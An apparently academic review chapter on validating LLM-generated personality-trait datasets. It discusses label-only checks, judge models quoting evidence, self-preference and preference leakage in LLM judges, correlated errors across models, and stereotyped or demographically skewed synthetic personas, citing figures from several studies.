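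### Common checks without human raters

After completing a dataset, researchers usually report some evidence that its labels are accurate. Much of this evidence comes from checks that involve no human raters, and a good way to assess such a check is to ask what kind of bad dataset would still pass it.

Label balance and label correlations are the weakest checks because they are computed from the labels alone. Floroiu cites both in support of his dataset, including the highest correlation of 0.19, but neither result would change if someone shuffled the essays so that each one had another essay's labels. He did not test the texts against their labels.

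Low correlations between the traits may not even be desirable. Floroiu himself mentions that psychologists group the five traits into two broader ones, plasticity (openness and extraversion) and stability (the other three), which would make little sense if the traits were unrelated. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, compared questionnaire answers from GPT with those of 111 Italian students, and argue that synthetic personality data has to reproduce the variability of human data and the way traits are organized in it. By that standard, correlations near zero could be a flaw, although they help a classifier tell the traits apart.

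Training a classifier and testing it on a held-out split is a better check, because the classifier would score poorly if the labels were shuffled. But it would still score well if the texts were full of stock phrases, so the 78.4% macro-F1 in *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* is only weak evidence that the labels are correct. A low score would be more informative, because it would suggest that the generator had written much the same text for different labels.

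A second model checked whether each of the 15,000 sentences in the same dataset fit its facet, clearly expressed one pole and used simple language. Ten psychology graduate students then judged a random 50 sentences per facet by the same criteria. The researchers compared the students' judgments with the model's and rewrote the sentences that the students or the model had flagged until no obvious errors remained. This comparison could have given a false acceptance rate for the model, but the paper doesn't report how often the students and the model disagreed. The students saw only about a tenth of the sentences, so the quality of the rest depends on the model's screening.

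Graded labels let researchers test whether a measurement of the texts rises with the requested level. Karny and colleagues wanted to predict a chatbot's personality from its system prompt, the standing instructions a user writes for it. They used their filtered responses to find a direction in Llama's internal activity for each trait, then scored each system prompt by how far it moved the model in that direction. To check the scores, they had Anthropic's Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each level from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

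This check is more demanding than telling two poles apart, because the levels in between have to come out roughly in order. But it still compares a model's request with a measurement from another model. Haiku also wrote the opposing prompts that the researchers used to derive the directions, so if its portrayal of empathy is odd, both the scores and the levels will reflect that. The fit probably looks somewhat better than it should, since the researchers used the same regression to choose which of Llama's layers to measure.

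In their user study, eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. The researchers could analyze 15 traits and concluded that participants misjudged 11 of them. They treated the scores as the truth, but no human raters had read the chatbots' replies and confirmed the scores, so where a participant and a score disagreed, the participant could have been right.

### Asking the judge for quotations

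Another approach is to make the judge quote the behavior it bases its verdict on. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models play users with assigned characteristics, so that companies can try out products on them. Its 400 trials tested ten characteristics, including politeness, humor, emoji use and long-windedness. Half of the simulated users had one pole of a characteristic and half had the opposite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was told which behavior to look for, read a record of what each user had done and decided whether the behavior was there. It found the intended behavior in 366 trials, or 91.5%. According to the paper, no human labels went into that figure.

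A judge model is easier to check when it quotes the text it is judging. A simple text search can confirm that the quoted words exist, and a reader can see whether they show the behavior or just restate the assigned characteristic. For characteristics like politeness, a quotation is nearly proof. One polite user asked "Might I kindly ask that you resend the document", while an impolite one wrote "Hey, you forgot the attachment. Again." A program could check emoji use by counting the emoji.

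Personality traits usually require more interpretation, and a judge can find a real quotation for the wrong answer. The text about the party contains both "nobody left until two", which supports high extraversion, and "that was the best part of the night", which supports low extraversion. A quotation shows some evidence for a verdict, but not that the judge weighed it against the rest of the text. The risk is greater if the judge knows the target, because it can look for support and stop when it finds some. Asking the judge for the best quotation for each pole before its verdict might help.

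The judge in these trials did reject some behavior. In the desktop-app trials, for example, it found that none of the five simulated users meant to be impolite were. But this doesn't show how it handles less obvious failures. The judge, Opus 4.8, also played the users in the trials that gave 91.5%. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played them, the same judge found the intended behavior in only 79.2% of trials. Part of the difference seems real, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed to be long-winded in all 20 attempts, which accounts for up to 5 of the 12 percentage points. Without human labels, though, there is no way to tell whether Opus 4.8 also judged its own writing more leniently.

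### Fourteen tests of one dataset

Running many checks doesn't help much if they share a weakness. Neuman and Cohen ran 14 tests on their utterances, which represent five personality types. For the human test, two graduate students trained in personality analysis sorted 100 utterances into the five types and agreed with each other on 95%. But GPT-4 had both generated the dataset and scored the utterances, and the 100 came from those it scored highest for the intended type and lowest for the others. The result therefore applies to the clearest examples. The students were also told that every utterance expressed one of the five types, so they couldn't answer that an utterance expressed none.

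GPT-4's own verdicts were less favorable. In one test, the researchers told it which type an utterance was meant to express and asked whether it did so authentically. GPT-4 said yes for 97 to 99% of the depressive, narcissistic and paranoid utterances, but for only 63% of the obsessive and 65% of the psychopathic ones. Naming the intended type should make agreement more likely, so the low rates for these two types are a reason to doubt their utterances. GPT-4 rejected almost 800 utterances in total, out of about 1,000 per type. The researchers nevertheless took the test as support for the dataset, and they report removing only duplicates.

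In another test, GPT-4 scored every utterance from 1 to 5 on all five types without being told which one was intended. Utterances meant to be psychopathic averaged 3.56 for psychopathic and 3.66 for narcissistic, while utterances for the other four types scored highest on their intended type, at 4.4 or more. The two types are related, as Neuman and Cohen point out, so a single label may not suit many of the psychopathic utterances. The students probably saw few of these, because their sample favored utterances with low scores on the other types.

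Several of the remaining tests reused these scores. A decision tree that predicted the label from GPT-4's five scores was right 79 to 96% of the time, depending on the type, which mostly confirms that the scores follow the labels. A classifier trained on only the 15 highest-ranked utterances per type, 75 in total, identified 80% of the rest correctly. A second classifier, trained on 70% of the dataset, got 65% right, compared with 20% for guessing. The first classifier's accuracy after so few examples suggests that the types differ in simple ways, perhaps because the utterances express them clearly or because they repeat the same clichés.

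Other tests applied the first classifier to text from other sources. It gave sad statements from a dialogue dataset higher depressive scores than proud ones, and gave proud statements higher narcissistic scores. This shows that something it learned carries over to new texts, but that may be mood, since anyone can be sad after losing a job without having a depressive personality. The classifier also scored the lines of four characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the results matched what the researchers expected, with Tyrion the most depressive and the High Sparrow the most obsessive. Here, too, the expectations were the researchers' own, and four characters are a very small sample.

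A dataset of crude caricatures would have done well on most of these tests, probably better than a subtle one. Exaggeration raises a judge's scores, makes the types easier for a classifier to separate, and strengthens the link between personality and mood. None of the 14 tests measured how often GPT-4 accepted an utterance that people would reject.

### A filter tested on people

Geng and colleagues did measure this. They picked ten of their traits at random and drew 100 responses, roughly in proportion to how many the judge had sorted as kept, middling or at the wrong pole. Because responses at the wrong pole were rare, the researchers included at least one for each trait. Four people, all colleagues or acquaintances of the researchers, read the scenario, the response and the names of the two poles, then chose one of the poles or "hard to tell". They didn't know which pole the response was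 meant to express or how the judge had scored it. The most common answer became the human label, with ties counted as "hard to tell".

Two annotators gave the same answer 76% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with the annotators 73% of the time. Geng and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The filter kept 82% of the responses in which people saw the intended pole and 37% of those in which they didn't. According to the human labels, 79% of the responses it kept showed the intended pole, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite pole.

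These figures imply that about 63 of the 100 responses showed the intended pole before filtering, so the filter raised the share of good labels from about 63% to 79%. About one label in five was still doubtful, even though the judge agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other. This is possible because people disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time and some responses were unclear, so a single person acting as the filter might have accepted many of the same responses. The false acceptance rate is based on only about 37 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

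The same filter could leave a larger or smaller share of wrong labels in another dataset, depending on the generator. In the earlier example, where 800 of 1,000 texts show their label, it would keep 656 good texts and 74 bad ones, so 10% of the kept labels would be wrong and 144 good texts would be lost. If only 500 of the texts showed their label, the filter would keep 410 good texts and 185 bad ones, and 31% of the kept labels would be wrong. A judge that worked well with a strong generator therefore needs to be checked again before it is used with a weaker one.

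Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is imperfect but argue that it is good enough for their purpose. They needed strong examples of each pole and averaged the model's internal activity over many responses, so losing some good examples does little harm. Ambiguous responses mainly weaken the signal, and only responses at the opposite pole work against it. If ambiguous responses contribute nothing, the average keeps about 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73 of its full strength and still points in the right direction. Because they consider small differences in the judge's scores unreliable, they used the scores only to sort responses into three groups.

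This is a reasonable defense, and it also applies to other uses that need only a strong contrast, such as training a chatbot toward one pole of a trait. But it depends on the errors differing from each other. If most of the wrongly accepted texts for low agreeableness are contemptuous, averaging will preserve the contempt, and adding more texts won't remove it.

The defense doesn't work for a dataset meant to test other judges. On the kept responses, a judge that always agreed with Geng and colleagues' annotators would match the assigned label only 79% of the time, while a judge that repeated all of the filter's mistakes would score 100%.

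## Choosing a judge that does not share the generator's errors

A judge that repeats a filter's mistakes will appear perfectly accurate on the filtered dataset. Two models might make the same mistakes for several reasons. A judge may favor text that it wrote itself (self-preference), or favor a model that was trained on its text or a related model's text (preference leakage). A judge with no connection to the generator may also misread the same texts (correlated errors). Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference, and knowing what each model was trained on helps to avoid preference leakage. Correlated errors can remain after both precautions, and human labels are needed to reveal them.

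### When a model judges its own text

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which judges favored answers they had written. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of "vibe-testing", or informally trying out models on one's own tasks, may offer a newer case. The researchers had models compare pairs of coding answers from the viewpoint of a particular user, such as a beginner or an experienced developer. On prompts tailored to the experienced developer, GPT-5.1 beat OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b 58% of the time, but both models were among the three judges. When the researchers counted only the third judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, GPT-5.1's win rate fell to 40%. GPT-5.1 may have favored its own answers, although Qwen3 may just have different preferences.

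Self-preference, a judge's liking for text in its own style, is a separate problem from misreading the trait, and how much it harms a filter probably depends on the question the judge gets. If the question is "Does this text show low extraversion?", a judge may be more likely to say yes to a text in its own style. The same would apply to a question about high extraversion, so the false acceptance rate would rise at both poles. If the judge instead rates extraversion from 0 to 100 without knowing the target, a general liking for the text wouldn't clearly raise or lower the score, except perhaps for traits like agreeableness, where one pole is more appealing. Hiding the target is therefore a simple protection against favoritism, but it doesn't correct a judge's wrong idea of the trait.

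Researchers can check whether a model favors its own texts by having two models each judge both models' texts. In *MatrAIx*, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only judge, and it found the intended behavior more often when it had played the users than when GPT-5.6 Sol had. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also judged both sets and found the same gap, the gap would probably be real. If it had instead found the behavior more often in its own trials, at least one judge would have been favoring its own texts.

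### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues used a crossed design of this kind to study a less obvious problem. A model trained on another model's text picks up some of its habits, so if the model that supplied the text is later the judge, it may favor this "student" almost as if it were reading its own text. A judge related to the supplier may do the same. Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between generator and judge: they are the same model, one descends from the other (through further training or training on the other's output), or they belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

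In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, which gave three students per small model. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, because that training often uses text from other models. Each of the three generators then judged every pair of students, picking the better answer to each question in two standard test sets, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

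These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini judges | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The preference leakage score is the mean of two percentages, one for each student. Each is the amount by which the student's win rate according to its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. This is (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9% for GPT-4o's student and (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9% for Gemini's, so the score is 18.4%. Zero means that the judges gave the same win rates, and a negative score means that each student had a higher win rate with the other's teacher as judge. If the students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates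 for the same student, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3.

Averaged over both test sets, the pair GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%, while GPT-4o and Llama scored only −0.1% and 1.7%. Either GPT-4o and Llama don't favor their own students, or their preferences are so similar that each favors the other's student as much as its own. The score can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it compares the judges with each other and not with people. Three annotators provided a partial answer by comparing students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against the annotators' choices, Gemini favored its students most and Llama least.

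The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the generator, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator descends from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator descends from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

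In the two rows on descent, a Mistral model trained on the judge's text wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral model. The judge favored the fresh model almost as much as it favored a model trained directly on its text. An open model trained on GPT-4o's output should therefore count as a relative of GPT-4o, even if another company released it. This rule is hard to apply because companies often don't disclose what their models were trained on.

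Small differences in the table mean little, because the results come from one pair of students and rewording the judges' prompts raised the same-model score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. The 2.8% also needs some caution, because the judges in that row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker than the generators. A judge that chooses more erratically will show less favoritism without being any more accurate.

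Much of the effect seems to come from style. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style but keep their content, and to 9.8% when the formatting was neutralized. The judges favored their students' answers without recognizing them. When asked to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse, although a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The effect was weakest for mathematics and stronger for subjective tasks like writing. Judging personality is closer to the subjective tasks.

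Telling the judge to be impartial didn't help. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labeled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's text. They measured error bias, the rate at which the judge wrongly prefers that answer minus the rate at which it wrongly prefers the other one. Error bias was 17.8 without any remedy, 18.3 with a warning against self-preference and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Contextual calibration, which estimates the judge's bias on similar held-out comparisons and adjusts its verdicts, worked best, reducing error bias to 7.3. A single adjustment for all comparisons raised it to 20.7, so a correction estimated on one kind of text probably shouldn't be applied to another.

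In all of these results, judges chose between two answers and assigned no trait labels, so the 23.6% can't be converted into a number of wrong labels. The closest case in personality research is a chatbot trained on trait texts from one model and then scored for extraversion by the same model or a related one. For filtering a dataset, the study supports only the conclusion that it is sensible to avoid a related judge when another is available, because judges respond to familiar style without recognizing it, particularly where criteria are loose. A trait classifier trained on the texts is not at risk in the same way, because it outputs only labels, which have no style for a judge to favor.

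### Different models with the same mistakes

A judge from another company avoids self-preference and usually reduces preference leakage. But it may have learned from much of the same web text as the generator, and both companies may have trained their models toward the same idea of a good answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

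Whether two models came from the same company made surprisingly little difference. On the first leaderboard, pairs from the same company agreed on their mistakes about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed 13.5 points more often. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company mattered slightly more than accuracy (6.6 points against 5.0), but average models from different companies still agreed about three times as often as chance would predict. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

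A third test is closer to judging personality because it has no answer key. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Some of this correlation must come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a pair too low, every model will appear to rate it too high. For this reason, it helps to have several people rate each text when testing a judge.

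Similar mistakes also affect which models a judge favors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. They also measured each judge's similarity to each of the other models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure resembles kappa, but zero means the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. It needs this adjustment because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right.

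Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects real quality, since the better models also resembled the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). The pattern also held for models outside the judge's family.

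The smaller judges in this study favored similar models more strongly than the larger ones did, so it would be a mistake to choose a weak judge in the hope that it will be wrong about different texts. But stronger judges have a problem too, since Goel and colleagues found that the more capable of 130 models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

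This evidence is correlational and comes mostly from questions with a known answer, so it can't show how often two models will misjudge the same trait. Still, two chatbots that learned to be unfailingly polite could both mistake any blunt refusal for low agreeableness.

Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding a second judge. Geng and colleagues' judge passed 37% of the responses in which people didn't see the intended pole. Suppose a researcher adds another judge with the same rate and keeps only the texts that both judges pass. If the judges' errors are independent, 0.37 × 0.37, or 14%, of the bad texts will get through. If the second judge passes 80% of the bad texts that the first one passed, 0.37 × 0.8, or 30%, will get through. In that case, adding the second judge helps little and probably removes some good texts too.

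### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Because models' errors are correlated, agreement among several of them is weak evidence that any of them is right. Itzhak and colleagues compared this agreement directly with human judgment. Six graduate students judged a total of 32 pairs of coding answers, deciding which answer in each pair better suited a described user, overall and on seven qualities such as clarity and tone. Three models judged the same pairs.

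For ordinary coding prompts, the models agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Pooled over the seven qualities, kappa was 0.34 in both cases. For prompts rewritten to suit the user, kappa was 0.51 between models but only 0.01 between models and people.

The data are too weak to prove that the models had a common taste that people didn't share. The second result comes from only eight pairs according to the main text, or ten according to the counts in the appendix. The students didn't agree with each other (kappa −0.05), and some admitted to skimming the longer answers. The researchers had also selected pairs on which the model judges largely agreed. On the selected pairs with rewritten prompts, the models always chose the same overall winner, but their kappa for such prompts in the full experiment was only 0.34. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

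The study is still a useful warning that models can agree on labels when people don't. Anyone validating a trait judge should therefore report agreement among people, among models, and between the two groups. If people agree with each other but not with the models, the models probably share an error. If people disagree with each other, the texts may not show the trait clearly enough for any label to be right, and more agreement between models won't change that.

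### Validation at second hand

Researchers often want to replace a judge with a newer or cheaper one. Instead of collecting human ratings again, they may compare the new judge with an older one already checked against such ratings. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses this method in a study of 53 traits, including the Big Five, empathy and patience. The study measured how strongly two open models showed each trait, first by default and then after the researchers changed the models' internal activity to strengthen that trait. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, which they could run on their own hardware.

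The researchers compared gpt-oss-20b as a judge with GPT-4.1-mini, which they say an earlier study had validated against human ratings. Both judges scored texts for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. A third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the texts, so neither judge was scoring its own writing. As the researchers strengthened each trait, the two judges' average scores rose and fell in similar ways, which the researchers took as support for using gpt-oss-20b in exploratory work.

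None of the three traits in the comparison belongs to the Big Five, and a judge that recognizes evil may still be poor at recognizing conscientiousness. Two judges can also disagree about many individual texts while their average scores follow the same curve. Both judges come from OpenAI, and in the main study gpt-oss-20b scored its own texts as well as those of Qwen3 8B. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out correlated bias would require an independent judge. The study had a psychologist assess which clinical traits were desirable, but not whether the texts showed them.

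A new judge can closely match an older one and still agree with people less often. Suppose that the older judge agrees with people on 85% of texts labeled high or low, and the new judge agrees with the older one on 90%. If the new judge is wrong on all of the 10% where they differ, it agrees with people on only 75% of the texts, and if it is right on all of them, it agrees with people on 95%. If someone then validates a third judge against the second and again finds 90% agreement, the third judge could agree with people on as few as 65%.

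As with a filtered dataset, if a new judge is tested by its agreement with the older one, a judge that copied every error of the older one would score higher than a judge that always agreed with people. This test can catch a replacement that fails badly, but it can't identify one that is better than the original. If the human ratings from the first validation are still available, the new judge can score the same texts and be compared directly with those ratings instead.

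### An order of preference

The evidence suggests the following order, from best to worst, for judges of otherwise similar ability:

1. A judge that did well against blind human ratings of texts from the same generator, for the same traits. This test counts wrongly accepted texts whatever caused them, so its result matters more than the judge's vendor. For comparing several generators, though, the judge should still not be related to any of them.
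2. A judge from another developer, with no known training on the generator's text, that did well against human ratings of other texts. It has shown that it can read the traits, but the new generator may make errors that were rare in those texts.
3. A judge from another developer that researchers have compared only with an older judge. This rules out gross failures, but the new judge may have the older one's errors.
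4. An untested judge from another developer. It avoids self-preference and probably most preference leakage, but nobody knows how well it reads the traits.
5. An untested judge from the generator's own family. The lower leakage scores for relatives suggest less favoritism than in the generator itself, but with another developer's model available there is little reason to accept any.
6. The generator itself, a model it descends from, or a model that descends from it. The leakage score was highest when one model did both jobs, and nearly as high when the generator descended from the judge. Li and colleagues didn't test a judge that had trained on the generator's text, but it may well have picked up the generator's taste. All of these judges are best kept for removing obvious failures such as refusals and empty answers.

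The first option takes less work than it may seem to, because a researcher can test any number of candidate judges against the same set of human ratings. If the researcher tries many judges, the best one's lead will be partly due to luck, so its false acceptance rate should be measured on rated texts that were not used to choose it.

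## Detecting stereotyped texts in the dataset

A judge with a low false acceptance rate rejects most mislabeled texts, but it may still accept many texts that are all alike. A stereotyped text shows a trait through its most typical and extreme signs, with little of the variation found among people. Blind human raters will usually confirm its label because the trait is so obvious. People can detect the problem only by looking at many texts together or comparing them with human writing.

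### How a stereotype becomes the correct answer

Take Marek, a quiet man who likes company and cooks every Thursday for whoever turns up. He writes to a friend: "Eight for soup this week, two of them new. I mostly listened. Walked Ines to her tram afterwards, and on the way back I asked the man from number 12 if he'd come next time." Three raters give the message 4, 4 and 3 out of 5 for extraversion, because the writer fills his home with people and keeps inviting more. Now suppose a researcher builds an extraversion dataset in the usual way:

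1. The prompt asks for messages from people high in extraversion and from people low in it.
2. The generator produces the most typical signs of each. The high messages have parties, exclamation marks and "everyone", and the low ones have books, evenings alone and people who would rather listen than talk.
3. A judge scores the messages from 0 to 100, and the researcher keeps the high ones that score above 70. A message like Marek's may turn up now and then, but the judge gives it 55, so it goes.
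4. A trait classifier trains on the rest. It learns to count exclamation marks and "party" toward high extraversion, and "listened" and short, flat sentences toward low.
5. The researcher tests a new judge on the same dataset. A judge that goes by noise gets nearly every message right. A judge that would also have understood Marek gets no credit for it, because no message like his is left.

The classifier labels Marek low in extraversion, and the new judge probably will too. Yet every message that survived step 3 may fit its label, so an audit of individual labels would find nothing wrong. The errors affect people who have a trait but express it unusually, such as sociable people who say little or shy people who write loud, funny messages.

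### Three separate faults

"Stereotyped" can refer to three faults, and a dataset can have one without the others. Exaggeration means the texts express the trait more strongly than the label calls for, as when "high" is supposed to mean above average but every text sounds extremely extraverted. Uniformity means texts with the same label are too similar. A thousand mildly sociable messages about Friday drinks would be uniform without being exaggerated. A false link means the label is correlated with something that isn't part of the trait, such as another trait or a demographic group. If most of the disagreeable characters are men, a classifier may learn to treat signs of a male writer as signs of disagreeableness.

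The faults need different remedies, and the remedy for one can cause another. A milder prompt reduces exaggeration but may still produce the same story every time. Personas add variety but can introduce false correlations.

### Too strong, too weak or at the wrong pole

Generators exaggerate some traits but fail to express others. Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B answer questions about their preferences and views as someone with a given level of a trait, from 1 to 5. A classifier based on GPT-4o then rated the level shown in each answer. Several of the models wrote highly agreeable text when prompted for low agreeableness. Most wrote calm text when prompted for high neuroticism, and nearly half of the neuroticism texts had no detectable sign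 of the trait. The models were also poor at expressing middle levels. When a model missed one, the text was usually clearly high or low, often at the end of the scale the model tended toward anyway.

These results are somewhat uncertain because the classifier agreed only partly with human annotators. Eight annotators rated 288 of the texts, with three people rating each text. When the classifier sorted texts into low, middle, high or impossible to tell, its F1 score against the annotators was 0.67 for agreeableness and only 0.50 for neuroticism. Some of the "calm" texts may therefore have seemed anxious to people. The bias toward high agreeableness is more credible, since it appeared in several models and fits how companies train chatbots to behave.

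The two poles of one trait can therefore have opposite faults. The high-agreeableness texts may be sugary, while many of the low-agreeableness texts are too friendly for their label. A filter will remove the friendly ones, and the remaining texts, which lack the generator's usual politeness, may well be the harshest.

The wording of the request also affects how extreme the characters are. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each described in three short phrases, and had GPT-4 Turbo fill in personality questionnaires for them. When the researchers asked for "cinematic" personas instead, they got characters like Indiana Jones, and the standard deviation of the psychopathy scores rose from 2.48 to 10.19.

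The cinematic personas' answers also matched the Big Five traits most closely. The researchers measured how strongly each question on a short Big Five questionnaire was tied to its own trait, where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.92 for the original personas and about 0.90 for personas that were supposed to be realistic. It rose to 0.94 when the prompt asked for Big Five terminology and to 0.95 for the cinematic personas. Caricature made the five-factor structure cleaner here, though researchers often present a clean structure as a sign that synthetic data is good.

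### Too little variation within a label

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, found the same tidiness in imitations of real people. GPT-4 answered a questionnaire as individuals whose Big Five profiles were known. Its scores matched theirs very closely, but its answers to different questions about the same trait agreed more than theirs did. The five traits were also more distinct from each other than in the human data. Carpi and De Vincenzo describe these factors as unrealistically pure. So a model can get someone's overall score right and still leave out the inconsistencies that most people have, like Marek's habit of inviting strangers and then barely speaking.

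In *The Personality Trap*, five models wrote personas from 826 completed questionnaires, then answered the questionnaire again as those personas. Extraversion had six yes-or-no questions, so scores ran from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's personas averaged 2.16 with a standard deviation of 2.85. If every persona had scored either 0 or 6, the same average would give a standard deviation of 2.88, so nearly all of them must have scored 0 or 6. Few, if any, were like Marek, who would answer some of the questions like an extravert and others like an introvert. The source questionnaires were almost as polarized, because GPT-4o had filled them in too, playing students whose ages and genders came from a real sample.

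Uniformity also appears when the prompt doesn't ask for any trait. Carpi and De Vincenzo had GPT-4 Turbo answer ten personality questions 150 times as "an Italian university student". The standard deviation of real students' answers to a question was typically above 1.2 points, but the model answered several questions nearly the same way every time. Its simulated students were also more agreeable, extraverted and open than the real ones, but less conscientious.

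These studies all used questionnaires or short descriptions. For longer texts, *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared 412 series of texts that people wrote over time (blogs, news and academic abstracts) with 1,236 series from three models. The researchers measured how much each series varied on features such as sentiment, readability and rough proxies for the Big Five. The models' writing varied less from one text to the next than people's did, even when a model could see the earlier texts. Using only these measures of variation, without the length and readability features, a classifier told human series from model series with over 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for labeling every series model-written.

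This kind of variation matters for trait labels because a trait describes a tendency. An anxious person sends plenty of calm messages, and a dataset in which every message from an anxious writer is anxious will teach a classifier to expect the trait each time. However, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, reports that reduced variety of style and vocabulary makes it harder to infer an author's characteristics from model-written text. The same dataset can show the prompted trait too clearly and lose the other differences that would make two extraverts sound like different people.

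### False links between traits and groups

de Winter and colleagues compared the correlations among their original 2,000 personas with published figures for people:

| Pair | GPT-4 personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and psychopathy | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Neuroticism and openness | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −0.72 | −0.43 |
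| Age and conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The link between age and conscientiousness is about right, and the one between agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) has the right direction but is too strong. The first three rows are more worrying because sociable personas tended to be callous and careless, a familiar type in fiction but not a pattern in the human data. A classifier trained on such characters could give a friendly, talkative person a lower conscientiousness score without any evidence of carelessness.

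de Winter and colleagues suggest that the model's correlations might even be purer than the human ones, because people's answers contain biases such as the wish to look good. This could explain part of the gap. People who flatter themselves will report more extraversion and less psychopathy, which would hide a positive correlation between the two. But it would take a great deal of flattery to turn 0.50 into 0.01, and nothing in the study shows that the model's figure is closer to the truth.

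The most striking evidence on demographic groups comes from *The Personality Trap*. Each model had to give its personas a gender, sexual orientation, race, religion and other attributes, although the questionnaires contained only personality answers. In one condition, the researchers changed the answers so that psychoticism (coldness and aggression) was as high as possible and left the other traits alone. These are the shares of women and of LGBTQ+ people among the personas:

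| Model | Women, original answers | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 30% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 3% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five models worked from the same questionnaires, so the differences in the first column come from the models. The researchers know of no literature that links high psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that the association could portray LGBTQ+ people as disordered. If GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cold and aggressive characters for a dataset, a classifier trained on it could learn to treat a mention of a same-sex partner as a sign of aggression.

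The usual check, having the personas answer the questionnaire again, would have missed the stereotyping. Claude's high-psychoticism personas averaged 5.51 out of 6 for psychoticism on the retest, which is an excellent result by that measure.

The share of politically progressive personas also jumped, from 35% to 98% for GPT-4o. The researchers consider this shift consistent with earlier studies that link high psychoticism to liberal views. But a modest correlation in people, even in the same direction, doesn't justify a population in which practically everyone with the trait has the same politics.

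Some links between traits and groups are real, so the dataset should show them at about the strength found in people. Wang and colleagues found that adding demographic details made GPT-4's emulated scores better at predicting outside criteria, though it also affected how well some traits matched the people's own scores. In Carpi and De Vincenzo's study, personas with details such as age, field of study and housing made the answers more varied but the relations between traits less like those in the human sample. Across the ten pairs of traits, the synthetic correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.37 without personas and 0.08 with them. With only ten pairs the difference is uncertain, but the personas did not improve the match.

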